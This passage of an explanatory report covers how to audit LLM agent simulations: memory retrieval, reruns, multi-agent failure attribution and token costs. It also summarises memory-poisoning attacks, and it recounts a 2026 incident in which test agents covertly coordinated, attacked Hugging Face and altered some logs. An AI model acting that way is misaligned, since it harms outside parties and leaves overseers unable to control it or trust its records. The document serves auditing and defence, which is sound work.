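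Finally, the methods score only what is in the prompt. In the invented case, the resident stays with probability 0.1 even without the note or the message, and neither score accounts for that. If a different model gave 0.75 without them and 0.8 with them, their scores would total only 0.05, and most of the explanation would lie in the model's training or in parts of the prompt that the office never varied. If the evacuation order didn't arrive, it gets no score, although its absence may be the whole reason the resident stayed. The office can test this by adding the order and rerunning the step, but only if somebody notices that it is missing. The same applies to a memory that the software stored but failed to retrieve at step 12.

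## How is an agent's memory audited?

To find a memory that the software stored but failed to retrieve, an auditor has to examine the memory store and the rule that selects memories from it. Neither the chain of thought nor an attribution score can reveal such a memory.

### The memory stream

Many simulations adapt the design in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which describes a simulation of 25 agents over two simulated days in a small town called Smallville. Each agent has a memory stream, a list of its experiences in plain language. Every entry has a description and timestamps for its creation and most recent retrieval. Most entries are observations such as "The refrigerator is empty", but the list also includes the agent's plans.

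The list soon grows too long for a prompt, so the software scores every entry and takes the highest-scoring ones that fit:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each simulated hour since the last retrieval, to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The language model rates an entry's importance from 1 to 10 when the software creates it. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation. A model turns both texts into vectors, and the software compares the vectors' directions.

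Before adding the three values, the software rescales each so that the lowest in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An entry's score therefore depends on the other entries, and one extreme new memory can change the order of the rest.

The agents also write reflections, which summarise earlier memories. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the model receives the 100 latest entries and proposes three questions about them. The software retrieves entries relevant to each question, and the model draws conclusions and cites the entries that support them. For example, one agent's reflection that he was dedicated to his research includes pointers to four entries. Later reflections can build on earlier ones.

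### The flood that the software left out

Suppose Resident 417's store also contains note 12, about a flood nine years ago that reached the kitchen. The prompt at step 12 has room for two notes, and the rescaled scores are:

| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31: false alarm two years ago | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| 88: sister plans to visit this afternoon | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.85 |
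| 12: flood nine years ago | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.55 |

The flood is the most important memory of the three, but it ranks too low to be retrieved. A log that lists only the retrieved notes shows what information the resident had, but an auditor reading it would have no reason to think of a flood. If the software also records the highest-ranked notes it rejected, the flood appears in third place as note 12.

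The separate scores also suggest why note 12 was not retrieved. The evacuation order doesn't mention water, so it resembles a note about an official alert more than a note about a wet kitchen. If the office added the word "flooding" and relevance rose to 0.95, note 12 would score 1.90 and displace the sister's visit. The official can easily test this. Even if the change works, the order may be fine and the simulation's retrieval rule may be poor, because a real person whose kitchen had flooded would probably not need the reminder.

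### How newer memory systems differ

The memory stream keeps old entries when new ones arrive, but many newer systems edit what they have stored. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) rebuilt the main memory designs and tested them on office and customer-service tasks. In the hardest tasks, a fact from an earlier session changed before the agent needed it. The table gives the range of success rates across three kinds of work, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent.

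| Design | What reaches the prompt | Success with changed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay | All earlier conversations | 95–100% |
| Retrieval | The passages closest in meaning | 35–70% |
| Summary | One summary, which a model rewrites after each session | 70–100% |
| Fact store | Separate facts, with new values replacing old ones | 75–100% |
| Fact store plus retrieval | Both | 50–80% |

Retrieval did badly because it returned the old and new values together without indicating which was newer. Adding retrieval to a fact store brought back the outdated values that the store had removed.

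According to *StaleBench* (2026), products such as Mem0 and LangMem resolve such conflicts by deciding what to do with each incoming memory, while Graphiti, which stores facts as links in a network, invalidates the link that the new fact contradicts.

Overwriting notes helps the agent but destroys evidence. If a note that the sister will come tomorrow replaces note 88 at step 20, the final memory store no longer shows what information the resident had at step 12.

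### Preserving the store and its history

An audit therefore starts with a snapshot, a complete copy of the store at a known step. With a memory stream, the copy must include the retrieval times, because every retrieval changes them and so changes later scores. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an auditor without a record of the retrieved memories can reconstruct them by running the retrieval again. For Resident 417, this would work only on the store as it stood at step 12.

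*ChronoMem*, by Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), takes a snapshot of the agent's whole memory store after every write and gives each version an identifier. Google's Vertex AI also keeps earlier versions, but separately for each memory, so restoring one memory doesn't restore the others. A user of ChronoMem can name a version or describe it, for example by asking to go back to before a trip to Paris. Given a description, the system chose the right version only 20.5% of the time on one set of long conversations. On a second set, the paper reports 33.4% in a table and 39.4% in the text.

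Auditors should use the identifiers and work on a copy. When ChronoMem returns to an earlier version, it deletes the later ones. An auditor who took the live store back to step 12 would lose the snapshots from the 38 steps that followed.

Snapshots show what changed but not why, so the software also has to log each operation. The fields below draw on *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), with rejected candidates added.

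| Operation | What to record |
|---|---|
| Write | The new text, its source, who or what wrote it, and how far the office trusts that source |
| Read | The query, the candidates and their scores, the cut, and the notes that entered the prompt |
| Edit or merge | The old and new text, and the entries that went into the new one |
| Deletion | The entry, who or what removed it, and the event that prompted the removal |

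If Resident 417 doesn't take the flood into account, an auditor can use these records to tell several explanations apart. The software may never have stored a memory of the flood, may have deleted it, or may have ranked it too low to include in the prompt. If the memory did reach the prompt, the explanation lies in what the model did with it.

Deletions need particular care when a model makes them. *StaleBench* tested a design in which each new statement prompts a model to keep, rewrite or delete the five closest facts. Over 329 statements, the model made 147 deletions, some of which removed facts about people or things the new statement wasn't about. For 13.3% of the facts tested, a search of the store returned no version of the fact. Without a deletion log, an auditor might assume that the agent had never learned these facts.

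### Tracing a summary to its originals

Suppose Resident 417's store contains the reflection "Official alerts are usually false", with pointers to note 31, which records a false alarm, and note 40, which records a neighbour's joke about the town's sirens. The auditor can then see that the agent formed a general rule from one false alarm and a joke. When a reflection cites another reflection, the auditor has to follow the pointers back to the original observations.

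In Park and colleagues' design, the model chooses the pointers by stating which entries support its conclusion, and that statement may be no more faithful than any other explanation it writes. The software should therefore also record every entry that was in the prompt when the model wrote the reflection.

Shah and Kathrotia measured how much links between each text and its sources help. They planted faults in 120 agent runs, including false sources, lost restrictions and incomplete returns to an earlier state. Their full records identified the step where the fault began in 98.3% of the runs. The figure fell to 48.3% without the links and to 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. They designed both the faults and the records, so faults that nobody anticipated would probably be harder to find. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that an auditor can't make up for missing links later,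 because the links also show which entries to delete or restore.

### Rerunning the decision

The records show what the resident could have drawn on. To find out whether a memory made a difference, the auditor can use leave-one-out. Tan and colleagues apply a version of it after an agent has done something harmful, in which the software also repeats the retrieval without the memory:

influence(mᵢ) = h(q, y) − h(q, f(q, R(q, M \ {mᵢ})))

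Here q is the request, y is the harmful output, M is the store and mᵢ is the memory under test. R retrieves memories from the store with mᵢ removed, f produces the agent's new output, and h scores how harmful an output is.

For Resident 417, h could be 1 for staying and 0 for leaving. The resident stayed in the observed run, so the first term is 1. If the resident stays in only 30 of 50 reruns with the store unchanged, removing nothing would give an average influence of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The office should also rerun the unchanged step many times and compare how often the resident stays with how often they stay after the removal.

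| Version of step 12 | Notes in the prompt | Runs that end in staying |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | False alarm, sister | 30 of 50 |
| False alarm removed from the prompt only | Sister | 24 of 50 |
| False alarm deleted from the store | Sister, flood | 10 of 50 |
| Flood added to the prompt | False alarm, sister, flood | 13 of 50 |

Deleting the false-alarm memory from the store lets the flood memory take its place in the prompt. An auditor who ran only that version would blame the false-alarm memory for the whole fall from 30 to 10. The second row shows that removing it without a replacement has a much smaller effect, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size. In this invented case, the absence of the flood memory mattered more than the presence of the false-alarm memory.

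A rerun without note 31 can still mislead if the reflection about official alerts stays in the store, because the reflection contains the note's main message. The auditor should therefore also try removing everything derived from the note. Like other leave-one-out scores, Tan and colleagues' score can be misleading when several memories act together. The server that runs the model may also keep calculations from old text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which saved calculations from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Starting each rerun in a fresh session avoids this.

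Replacing an agent's memories with neutral content is a useful check on the results of deleting them. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of agents in four systems. Changes to detailed records of earlier tasks usually changed the agents' performance, while changes to short summaries often had little effect. In one system that stored only summaries, removing them lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols made little difference. Testing deletion alone would have suggested that the agents were using the advice in the summaries.

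### Interviewing the agent

It is much easier to ask the agent what it remembers. Park and colleagues put 25 questions to their agents, such as "Who is running for mayor?" and "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" They then had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. Agents with the full memory system ranked above versions with parts of it disabled, and above answers that people had written in character. This is a test of plausibility, and some of the believable agents made mistakes:

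- Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard that Sam was standing.
- Tom knew what he planned to discuss at a Valentine's Day party but wasn't sure that there was a party.
- Isabella correctly said that Sam was a candidate, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her.
- Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the economist who died in 1790.

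The researchers also used interviews to measure how news spread. Over two days, the number of agents who knew about the party rose from one to 13. For each agent who claimed to know, the researchers searched its memory stream and found the conversation in which it had heard the news. They ran the same check when they asked agents about one another, and found that 6 of 453 answers were made up. But they didn't check "no" answers against the memory stream, so they would have counted an agent like Rajiv, whose memory stream contained the news, as uninformed.

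An interview is weaker evidence than the store because the question affects what the software retrieves. If the official asks Resident 417 about past floods, note 12's relevance might rise to 1 and its score to 1.95, while the other two notes drop. The resident would then describe the flood in detail, and the official might wrongly conclude that this memory had influenced the resident at step 12. The question would also reset note 12's retrieval time, making the software more likely to retrieve it again.

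Telling the agent to answer as if it were still at step 12 doesn't solve the problem. Su and colleagues gave small models a full conversation history and told them to ignore everything after a certain point. Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.3% on questions about the earlier state, compared with 36.1% when ChronoMem restored an earlier version of the memory. Interviewing the agent can suggest where to look, but the auditor should interview a restored copy and check every answer against the memory entries.

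### False and planted entries

A false memory may come from an honest mistake, such as a resident misreading a message, or from a deliberate attempt to change the agent's behaviour. Tan and colleagues studied attacks in which someone without direct access to the memory store adds false records by using the agent normally. The harm may appear long after the conversation that caused it.

The method combines the influence score with a search for entries that contradict similar ones. With planted records making up about a fifth of the store, the attack on a question-answering agent based on GPT-4o succeeded 70% of the time. After the method removed the entries it ranked as most suspicious, the attack never succeeded. When the same number of entries was deleted at random, it succeeded 74% of the time. The method became less reliable as the share of planted records grew. It can also flag true entries,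 because an unusual entry isn't necessarily false. If note 12 is the only one that mentions a flood, a search for unusual entries might flag it even though it's the memory the resident most needs.

### Lost qualifications and undue authority

Suppose a neighbour writes to Resident 417, "I heard the order is only for people by the river", and the software stores "The order applies only to people by the river." The software has kept the claim but dropped "I heard", so a rumour now reads like an official instruction. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse.

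The test used 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task. In one, the user states the claim directly, while in the other it comes only from a source that can't authorise the action, such as an outside report or a suggestion the user never accepted. Seven models then turned the histories into memories, each following seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

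The problem appeared in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the other one stored none of the unauthorised claims. Overall, 17.8% of these claims gained undue authority when stored, 8.2% were stored with the limits of their source, and 74.0% were not stored. About two-thirds of the stored claims therefore gained undue authority.

The researchers also gave agents memories with the source removed. The agents took the action in 50.3% of the cases where it was forbidden and 49.4% of the cases where it was required, so they weren't distinguishing between them. Naming the source in the memory's wording reduced the rate in forbidden cases only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label for what the memory could authorise reduced it to 5.8%, even with the wording unchanged.

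In a test of the whole process, with a model assigning the labels, forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the agent completed about as many permitted tasks as before. The test used only one combination of models, and even with no failures in 350 cases, the true failure rate could still be almost 1%. Labels also can't restore information that the software didn't store, and in this test it failed to store 94 of the 350 claims that users had made themselves.

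Summaries can deteriorate even when every source is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 repeatedly condensed solutions to puzzles into general lessons. In one test, the model could solve all 19 puzzles without any memory, but its accuracy fell as it kept rewriting the lessons. If the sources are kept, an auditor can compare each version of a summary with them and find the rewrite that introduced the error.

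### Outdated facts

A memory can also be true when the software stores it and false by the time the agent uses it. If one note records that a bridge is open and a later one records that it has closed, both were accurate when written. The auditor therefore needs to know the date each fact held and the date the agent learned it. Without both dates, the auditor could wrongly fault an agent for crossing the bridge after it closed but before the agent learned of the closure.

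An agent may have the newer fact and still not act on it. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly contradicted an old memory. Models could identify the memory as outdated but fail to apply the update. They were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact. For example, Resident 417 might say in an interview that the bridge is closed, then plan a route across it when the official asks how long the crossing will take.

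### What a memory audit can't settle

A memory can be in the prompt without the agent using it. Mishra and Mishra found 55 tasks in which retrieval had supplied the current value of a changed fact, and the agent acted on it in only 30. Their automatic check sometimes missed a value that the agent had reformatted, so the true number of tasks in which the agent used the value may be somewhat higher.

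The memory store doesn't contain what the model learned in training. Yuriko's claim about her neighbour came from that training, and no entry in her memory stream would explain it. Zhao and colleagues found that on tasks that mainly require general knowledge, agents often did well without relying on their stored experience. Resident 417 might stay because the model was trained on many stories about stubborn old people in floods. In that case, the resident would usually stay even with an empty store.

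An agent's memory spreads personal data further than an ordinary log does. If a person whose survey answers shaped the persona asks for erasure, deleting the original answers leaves their content in any reflection that drew on them and in every earlier snapshot. The office can use the links from summaries to their sources to help find these copies. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the conversations behind a memory for as long as the memory exists, so that the links to those conversations keep working.

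## Can logs show which agent caused the outcome of a simulation?

A memory audit examines one agent, but an official may need to explain an outcome that many agents produced together. Suppose a team of agents prepares a school as a shelter, but the school is locked when the evacuation buses arrive. The official can reasonably ask which agent made the mistake and at which step. Suppose instead that 600 of the 1,000 residents stay at home. There may be no agent to blame, because the outcome came from thousands of decisions in which residents reacted to one another.

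### Finding the decisive mistake

The log of the shelter task might contain these three steps:

- At step 3, the planning agent chooses the school.
- At step 5, the register agent reads last year's entry and reports that the school is available.
- At step 8, the transport agent sends the buses without confirming that the school is open, although its instructions require this.

The log's responsibility fields identify who did what, but not which action made the task fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, propose a test. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the same run with a correct action in place of what agent i did at step t. The mistake is decisive if

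Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

When several mistakes pass the test, the earliest counts as the cause. A correct reading of the register at step 5 would have prevented the failure, and so would a confirmation at step 8, so the rule selects the register agent. This rule is useful to a developer who wants to fix the first fault, but a manager might hold the transport agent more responsible because it broke an explicit instruction.

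The corrected run is also hypothetical. The definition assumes every later action is adjusted to be correct, but in a real rerun the transport agent might make a new mistake.

Zhang and colleagues used this definition to build Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and step in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion, so some reference answers are negotiated judgments. The benchmark in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead allows a run to have several steps that cause failure, and combines different annotations.

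### How often automated judges are right

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the labelled agent and step. GPT-4o read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly picked the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The table averages their results over two kinds of system, with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the original question.

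| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

One method had the highest accuracy at identifying the responsible agent (53.5%), and another had the highest at identifying the step (14.2%). Having a model read the log one step at a time identified the right step only slightly more often than guessing, and having it read the whole log did worse than guessing.

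Finding the agent is easier than finding the step, partly because an agent usually acts more than once. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. Suppose the register agent acted at steps 2, 5 and 7 and made the error at step 5. A judge that chose any of these steps would name the right agent, but a developer would need to know that the error was at step 5 to repair it.

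Longer logs make the task much harder. In the longest logs that Zhang and colleagues tested, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. The evacuation simulation is far longer, with 50,000 turns. The judges were more useful for narrowing a search. When they read the whole log, they came within five steps of the labelled mistake in 43.1% of the cases from hand-built systems. They were also better at finding patterns across many failures. All three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive mistakes most often, which would help a manager decide which component to improve first.

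Newer models do better but still usually miss the right step. *ReCast* (2026) tested the one-step-at-a-time method with Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. It used Who&When and TraceElephant, a benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). The models found the right step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of logs.

*StepFinder* (2026) presents a specialised method that uses a language model only to turn each step into numbers. A separate model then uses those numbers to calculate how anomalous the step is. The paper reports significantly better results than language-model judges on Who&When, at a lower cost. The method gives extra weight to early steps, which may help on Who&When because the benchmark always labels the earliest decisive mistake, but could mislead an auditor when a later mistake mattered more.

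*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how a mistake spreads from one step to later ones. It reports that its method had the highest step accuracy of those compared on both parts of Who&When. Every method was still much better at identifying the agent than the step, and the new method identified agents less accurately on longer logs. For now, an auditor can use an automated judge's answer to decide where to look first, but still has to check the step and, if possible, rerun it.

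### When only the text survives

All these methods need a log that shows which agent did what. Suppose the shelter team's only surviving output is a situation report copied into an email. Several agents wrote parts of it, and nothing marks where one agent's text ends and the next begins.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, a method that marks the text as the agents write it. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of its next token. A reader shouldn't notice the difference, but an auditor who holds all the keys can test which one fits each passage.

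In a simplified version, a key assigns +1 or −1 to every possible next token, in a pattern that depends on the tokens before it. The software makes the +1 tokens slightly more likely. The auditor then averages the values over a window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × Σ xⱼ(a)

Here xⱼ(a) is the value that agent a's key assigns to token j, and the sum runs over the w tokens starting at position t. Suppose the transport agent's key scores 40 tokens in a 64-token window as +1 and the other 24 as −1. The average is 16/64 = 0.25. If the register agent's key scores 33 as +1 and 31 as −1, its average is 0.03, so the transport agent probably wrote the passage. The auditor moves the window along the text and looks for places where another key starts to have a higher average.

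In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models that tried to tell the agents apart from the text alone got less than 33% right. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, came much closer to the new method. The better one trailed it by 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points in each setting, so most of the gain over the language models comes from watermarking in general.

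Knowing which agent wrote each passage doesn't establish which one made the mistake. To test whether it helps, Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from Who&When logs, used the method to restore them and asked a judge to find the agent responsible for the failure. The judge was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the restored names. The low baseline is unsurprising, because a judge can hardly identify an agent whose name is missing from the log. Random guessing is a better comparison. Zhang and colleagues put its accuracy at 29.1% for the automatically generated systems that made up most of this test, so an auditor who knew which agents had taken part could have done about as well by picking one at random.

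It is also unclear how much removing the names reduced accuracy. Nian and colleagues say the judge was a small Llama model, but their baseline results for intact logs match, to two decimal places, those that Zhang and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. Some of the difference between intact and stripped logs may therefore come from a change of judge.

The method works only if somebody sets it up beforehand. The office would need to control how the model chooses its tokens, which is possible with an open-weight model but usually not with one that a provider hosts. Every agent must use its own key, and the auditor needs a register of the keys. Replacing personal details with placeholders barely affected the results, but translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by more than five percentage points. Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the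 marks. The method recovers only the order of the passages in the final text, not which agents exchanged messages while preparing it.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with many agents that it meant to isolate from one another. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct what happened.

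The two main sources were a copy of the improvised message board, where about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and raw chains of thought. The transcripts showed which agents wrote and read each message and what those agents did next.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely or certain author for another six. The first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, was much less complete. METR initially traced only three of 15 messages about the attack to an author in that set, and OpenAI later estimated that it contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity. An auditor with only that set might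 have blamed agents simply because their transcripts were in it.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example in a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 14:00 at one entry and 14:10 twenty entries later, the tenth entry after the first would be estimated at 14:05. This assumes that every entry took equally long, so the estimates can be wrong when one action runs for several minutes. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times, which METR used to check its estimates.

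METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including participation in the attack and attempts to deceive people. Nobody could have read so much material in six days, but the searches added a source of error. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misrepresented their behaviour.

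The remaining gaps limited what the investigators could establish:

| Missing or unreliable record | What METR reported |
|---|---|
| Messages sent elsewhere | Agents also communicated through other channels, probably for a small minority of relevant messages |
| Activity lost when an agent's working environment was reset | About 3–4% of activity after agents had found the board |
| Ends of transcripts | An unknown share stopped too early |
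| Results of some actions | Agents had altered records in about 7% of transcripts, in small and obvious tests |

METR found no large or subtle alterations in the logs but could not rule them out. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report explains the difference, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

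The records show in detail what each agent did, including which agent founded the message board and which became an important coordinator. During its active periods, this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. When METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator, either directly or through other agents.

But many agents were already pursuing the same projects before the coordinator organised them. Without the coordinator, the attack might have failed, or another agent might have taken over the role. Testing this would require rerunning the event without it, and METR had no access to the model behind about 95% of the participating agents because OpenAI had deactivated that model.

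The conditions that the agents shared explain more of the outcome than any single agent's decision does. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board, which suggests that agents turned to it when they couldn't make progress. OpenAI also found in earlier training runs that agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. Searching the July transcripts for the earliest decisive mistake would miss this history.

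After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into systems outside its task. Preliminary experiments suggest that using the software and general instructions from OpenAI's public products could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. The experiments compared conditions rather than agents, and they were run by the company under investigation, but their results are more useful for preventing a repeat than knowing which agent posted the first message.

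### When no single agent is the cause

A group can produce an outcome that nobody would expect from its members' individual reasons. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a simple case in 1978 that can also be applied to an evacuation. Suppose each of the 100 residents of a street waits until a certain number of neighbours have left. One resident will leave before anyone else has, the next waits for one neighbour to leave, the next waits for two, and so on up to 99. The first resident leaves, which persuades the second, and soon everyone has gone.

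Now suppose the resident who needed one departure needs two instead. The first resident still leaves, but nobody else will follow after one departure, so the other 99 stay. The two streets differ only in what one resident needs, and the average number of departures a resident needs has risen by only 0.01.

An auditor who reads the second street's chains of thought will find 99 versions of "too few of my neighbours have left". Each reason could be faithful to the decision it describes, but together they don't explain why one resident left instead of 100, because residents on the first street would have given the same reason if asked early enough.

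Searching for a decisive mistake doesn't help either, because the test identifies all 99 remaining residents as decisive. If any one of them had left, there would have been two departures. That would have been enough for the residents who needed two departures to leave, and then everyone else would have followed. Choosing the earliest decisive agent would single out one resident only because the software processed that resident first.

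An accurate explanation describes the distribution of thresholds and the gap near its lower end. No single resident's trajectory shows this distribution, because it is a property of the whole street. With LLM residents, the thresholds aren't written down either. They depend on the persona, the retrieved notes, the wording of the neighbours' messages and the model's training, and they can vary from one run to the next.

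### Rerunning the whole simulation

To explain a collective outcome, the office can change one condition, run the complete simulation several times and compare the results with those of unchanged runs. Within each version, every run should use a different random seed, which determines things like where residents start and how long messages take to arrive. Both versions should use the same set of seeds, so that neither gets easier conditions by chance.

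Suppose the office tries four versions with 20 seeds each:

| Version | Runs in which most residents stayed |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 of 20 |
| Resident 417 leaves at step 12 | 7 of 20 |
| Reworded evacuation order | 4 of 20 |
| No messages between neighbours | 0 of 20 |

About 600 residents stayed in the eight unchanged runs where most did, and about 200 stayed in the other 12. The average, 360, doesn't describe any of the runs. Reporting only the average would hide that the same assumptions can lead to two very different evacuations, and reporting a single run would show only one of them.

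Resident 417 made no clear difference. The reworded order may have helped, but a difference between eight runs and four could easily be due to chance. Removing the neighbours' messages had a much clearer effect, so the mass refusals probably depended on residents influencing one another. The office should repeat that version with neutral messages in place of the removed ones, since neighbours may also have been passing on information about the hazard.

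The office can also find out when the outcome became likely. It takes a run in which 600 residents stayed, restores the state at a chosen step and continues from there 20 times. If most residents stay in nine of 20 continuations from step 10, but in 19 of 20 from step 15, something between those steps largely settled the result. An auditor can then focus on the messages sent in that interval. Restoring the state requires a snapshot of every agent's memory, the residents' positions and any undelivered messages. The number of runs grows quickly as the office tests more conditions and steps.

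The reruns explain the simulation's behaviour, which may not match the town's. If the model exaggerates how readily people copy their neighbours, the office will correctly find that messages caused the simulated refusals but may still draw the wrong lesson for a real evacuation.

### Explicit rules instead of language models

Modellers who work with written rules have a more basic objection to LLM agents. They use simulations to find out which assumptions produce which outcomes, and an LLM obscures that link. When the office changes a persona from "trusting" to "wary", the model may also make the resident older, less sociable or more anxious, because those traits went together in its training text. Behaviour can also change abruptly, as when a single word made Fan and colleagues' lottery players reckless. A pattern that appears after such a change can't be attributed to trust alone. If the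 provider then updates the model, the pattern may disappear even though the office's assumptions haven't changed.

The proposed remedy is to let explicit rules make the residents' decisions and to use the LLM only before or after the run. Beforehand, it could read interviews with people who lived through an evacuation and draft a rule such as this:

leave if trust × hazard + 0.4 × share of neighbours who have left > 0.5

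People would check the draft against the interviews and other data, and the simulation would then use the rule without calling the model. Resident 417, who scored 0.18 under the simpler rule, now leaves once more than 80% of the neighbours have gone. To test the neighbours' influence, the office can change 0.4 to 0 and be sure nothing else has changed.

After the run, an LLM could read the log and suggest, for example, that the residents of one street stayed because a blocked bridge had delayed the first departures. A modeller would test this by rerunning the simulation with the bridge open. If the suggestion is wrong, the office has wasted a test, but the LLM hasn't affected the outcome it was asked to explain.

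Some designs fall in between, such as Ma and colleagues' system, in which the LLM picks a destination and an engine checks it. This check doesn't make the choice of exit any easier to explain.

Even when the rules are explicit, a simulation's outcome may not be traceable to one agent. Every agent in Granovetter's street follows a simple rule, yet no single agent causes the outcome. The explicit rules do let the modeller trace the outcome to the distribution of thresholds and show exactly how it changes when one threshold moves. But an explicit rule can still be wrong. If an LLM drafted the figure of 0.4 without good evidence, the simulation will consistently apply an invented number.

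The remedy also gives up much of what made LLM agents attractive. Residents who follow the rule can't misunderstand the order, start a rumour, negotiate with a neighbour or decide to wait for a sister unless the designers have written rules for these possibilities. The office can therefore no longer use the simulation to discover a reason that nobody had considered. The rule above also doesn't depend on the wording of the order, so the office couldn't use it to find out whether a clearer message would have persuaded Resident 417 to leave.

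## How do the costs grow with the number of agents and steps?

An office that keeps its LLM residents can still discover reasons that nobody wrote into a rule, but it has to pay for the records and reruns that reveal them. There are five separate costs:

- Delay is the time an agent waits while the software checks an action and writes the log entry.
- Storage holds the text and records that the office keeps.
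- Extra reasoning is text that the model writes only so that somebody can read it later.
- Model passes are the times a model rereads a prompt to produce an attribution score or a rerun.
- Review is the time that a person or another model spends reading the results.

### Counting the tokens

Let M be the number of agents, T the number of steps, and L the number of tokens that each step adds to an agent's history. Assume for now that every prompt contains the agent's full history, that agents don't receive one another's messages, and that the provider charges the same price for every input token.

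If the office stores each new piece of text once, it keeps MTL tokens. Storing every prompt takes more space because the prompts get longer. A resident's prompt has L tokens at step 1, 2L at step 2 and tL at step t, so the total is

ML(1 + 2 + … + T) = MLT(T + 1)/2

The simulation itself reads this many tokens, since the model has to read each prompt once.

Leave-one-out, which reruns a decision without each input in turn, grows faster still. At step t, the prompt contains t pieces of text. The auditor needs t shortened prompts of (t − 1)L tokens each, plus the full prompt for comparison:

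t(t − 1)L + tL = t²L

Over all agents and steps this comes to

ML(1² + 2² + … + T²) = MLT(T + 1)(2T + 1)/6

For one resident who takes three steps of 300 tokens, the new text is 900 tokens, the prompts add up to 300 + 600 + 900 = 1,800, and leave-one-out reads 300 + 1,200 + 2,700 = 4,200. For the evacuation, with M = 1,000, T = 50 and L = 300, the totals are:

| Task | Formula | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
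| Store only new text | MTL | 15 million |
| Store every prompt | MLT(T + 1)/2 | 382.5 million |
| Leave-one-out on every action | MLT(T + 1)(2T + 1)/6 | about 12.9 billion |

Leave-one-out therefore reads (2T + 1)/3 times as many tokens as the simulation, or about 34 times as many. The number of agents cancels out of this ratio, so it would be the same for a town of 10,000 residents, but it grows with the number of steps. With 100 steps, the new text doubles, the prompts take about four times as many tokens, leave-one-out takes about eight times as many, and the ratio rises to 67.

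These figures assume one pass for each version of the prompt, which is enough if the software can read the model's probability for the recorded action. If the provider doesn't disclose that probability, the auditor has to run each version many times and count the outcomes. With 50 runs per version, the total rises to about 644 billion tokens.

### What the tokens cost

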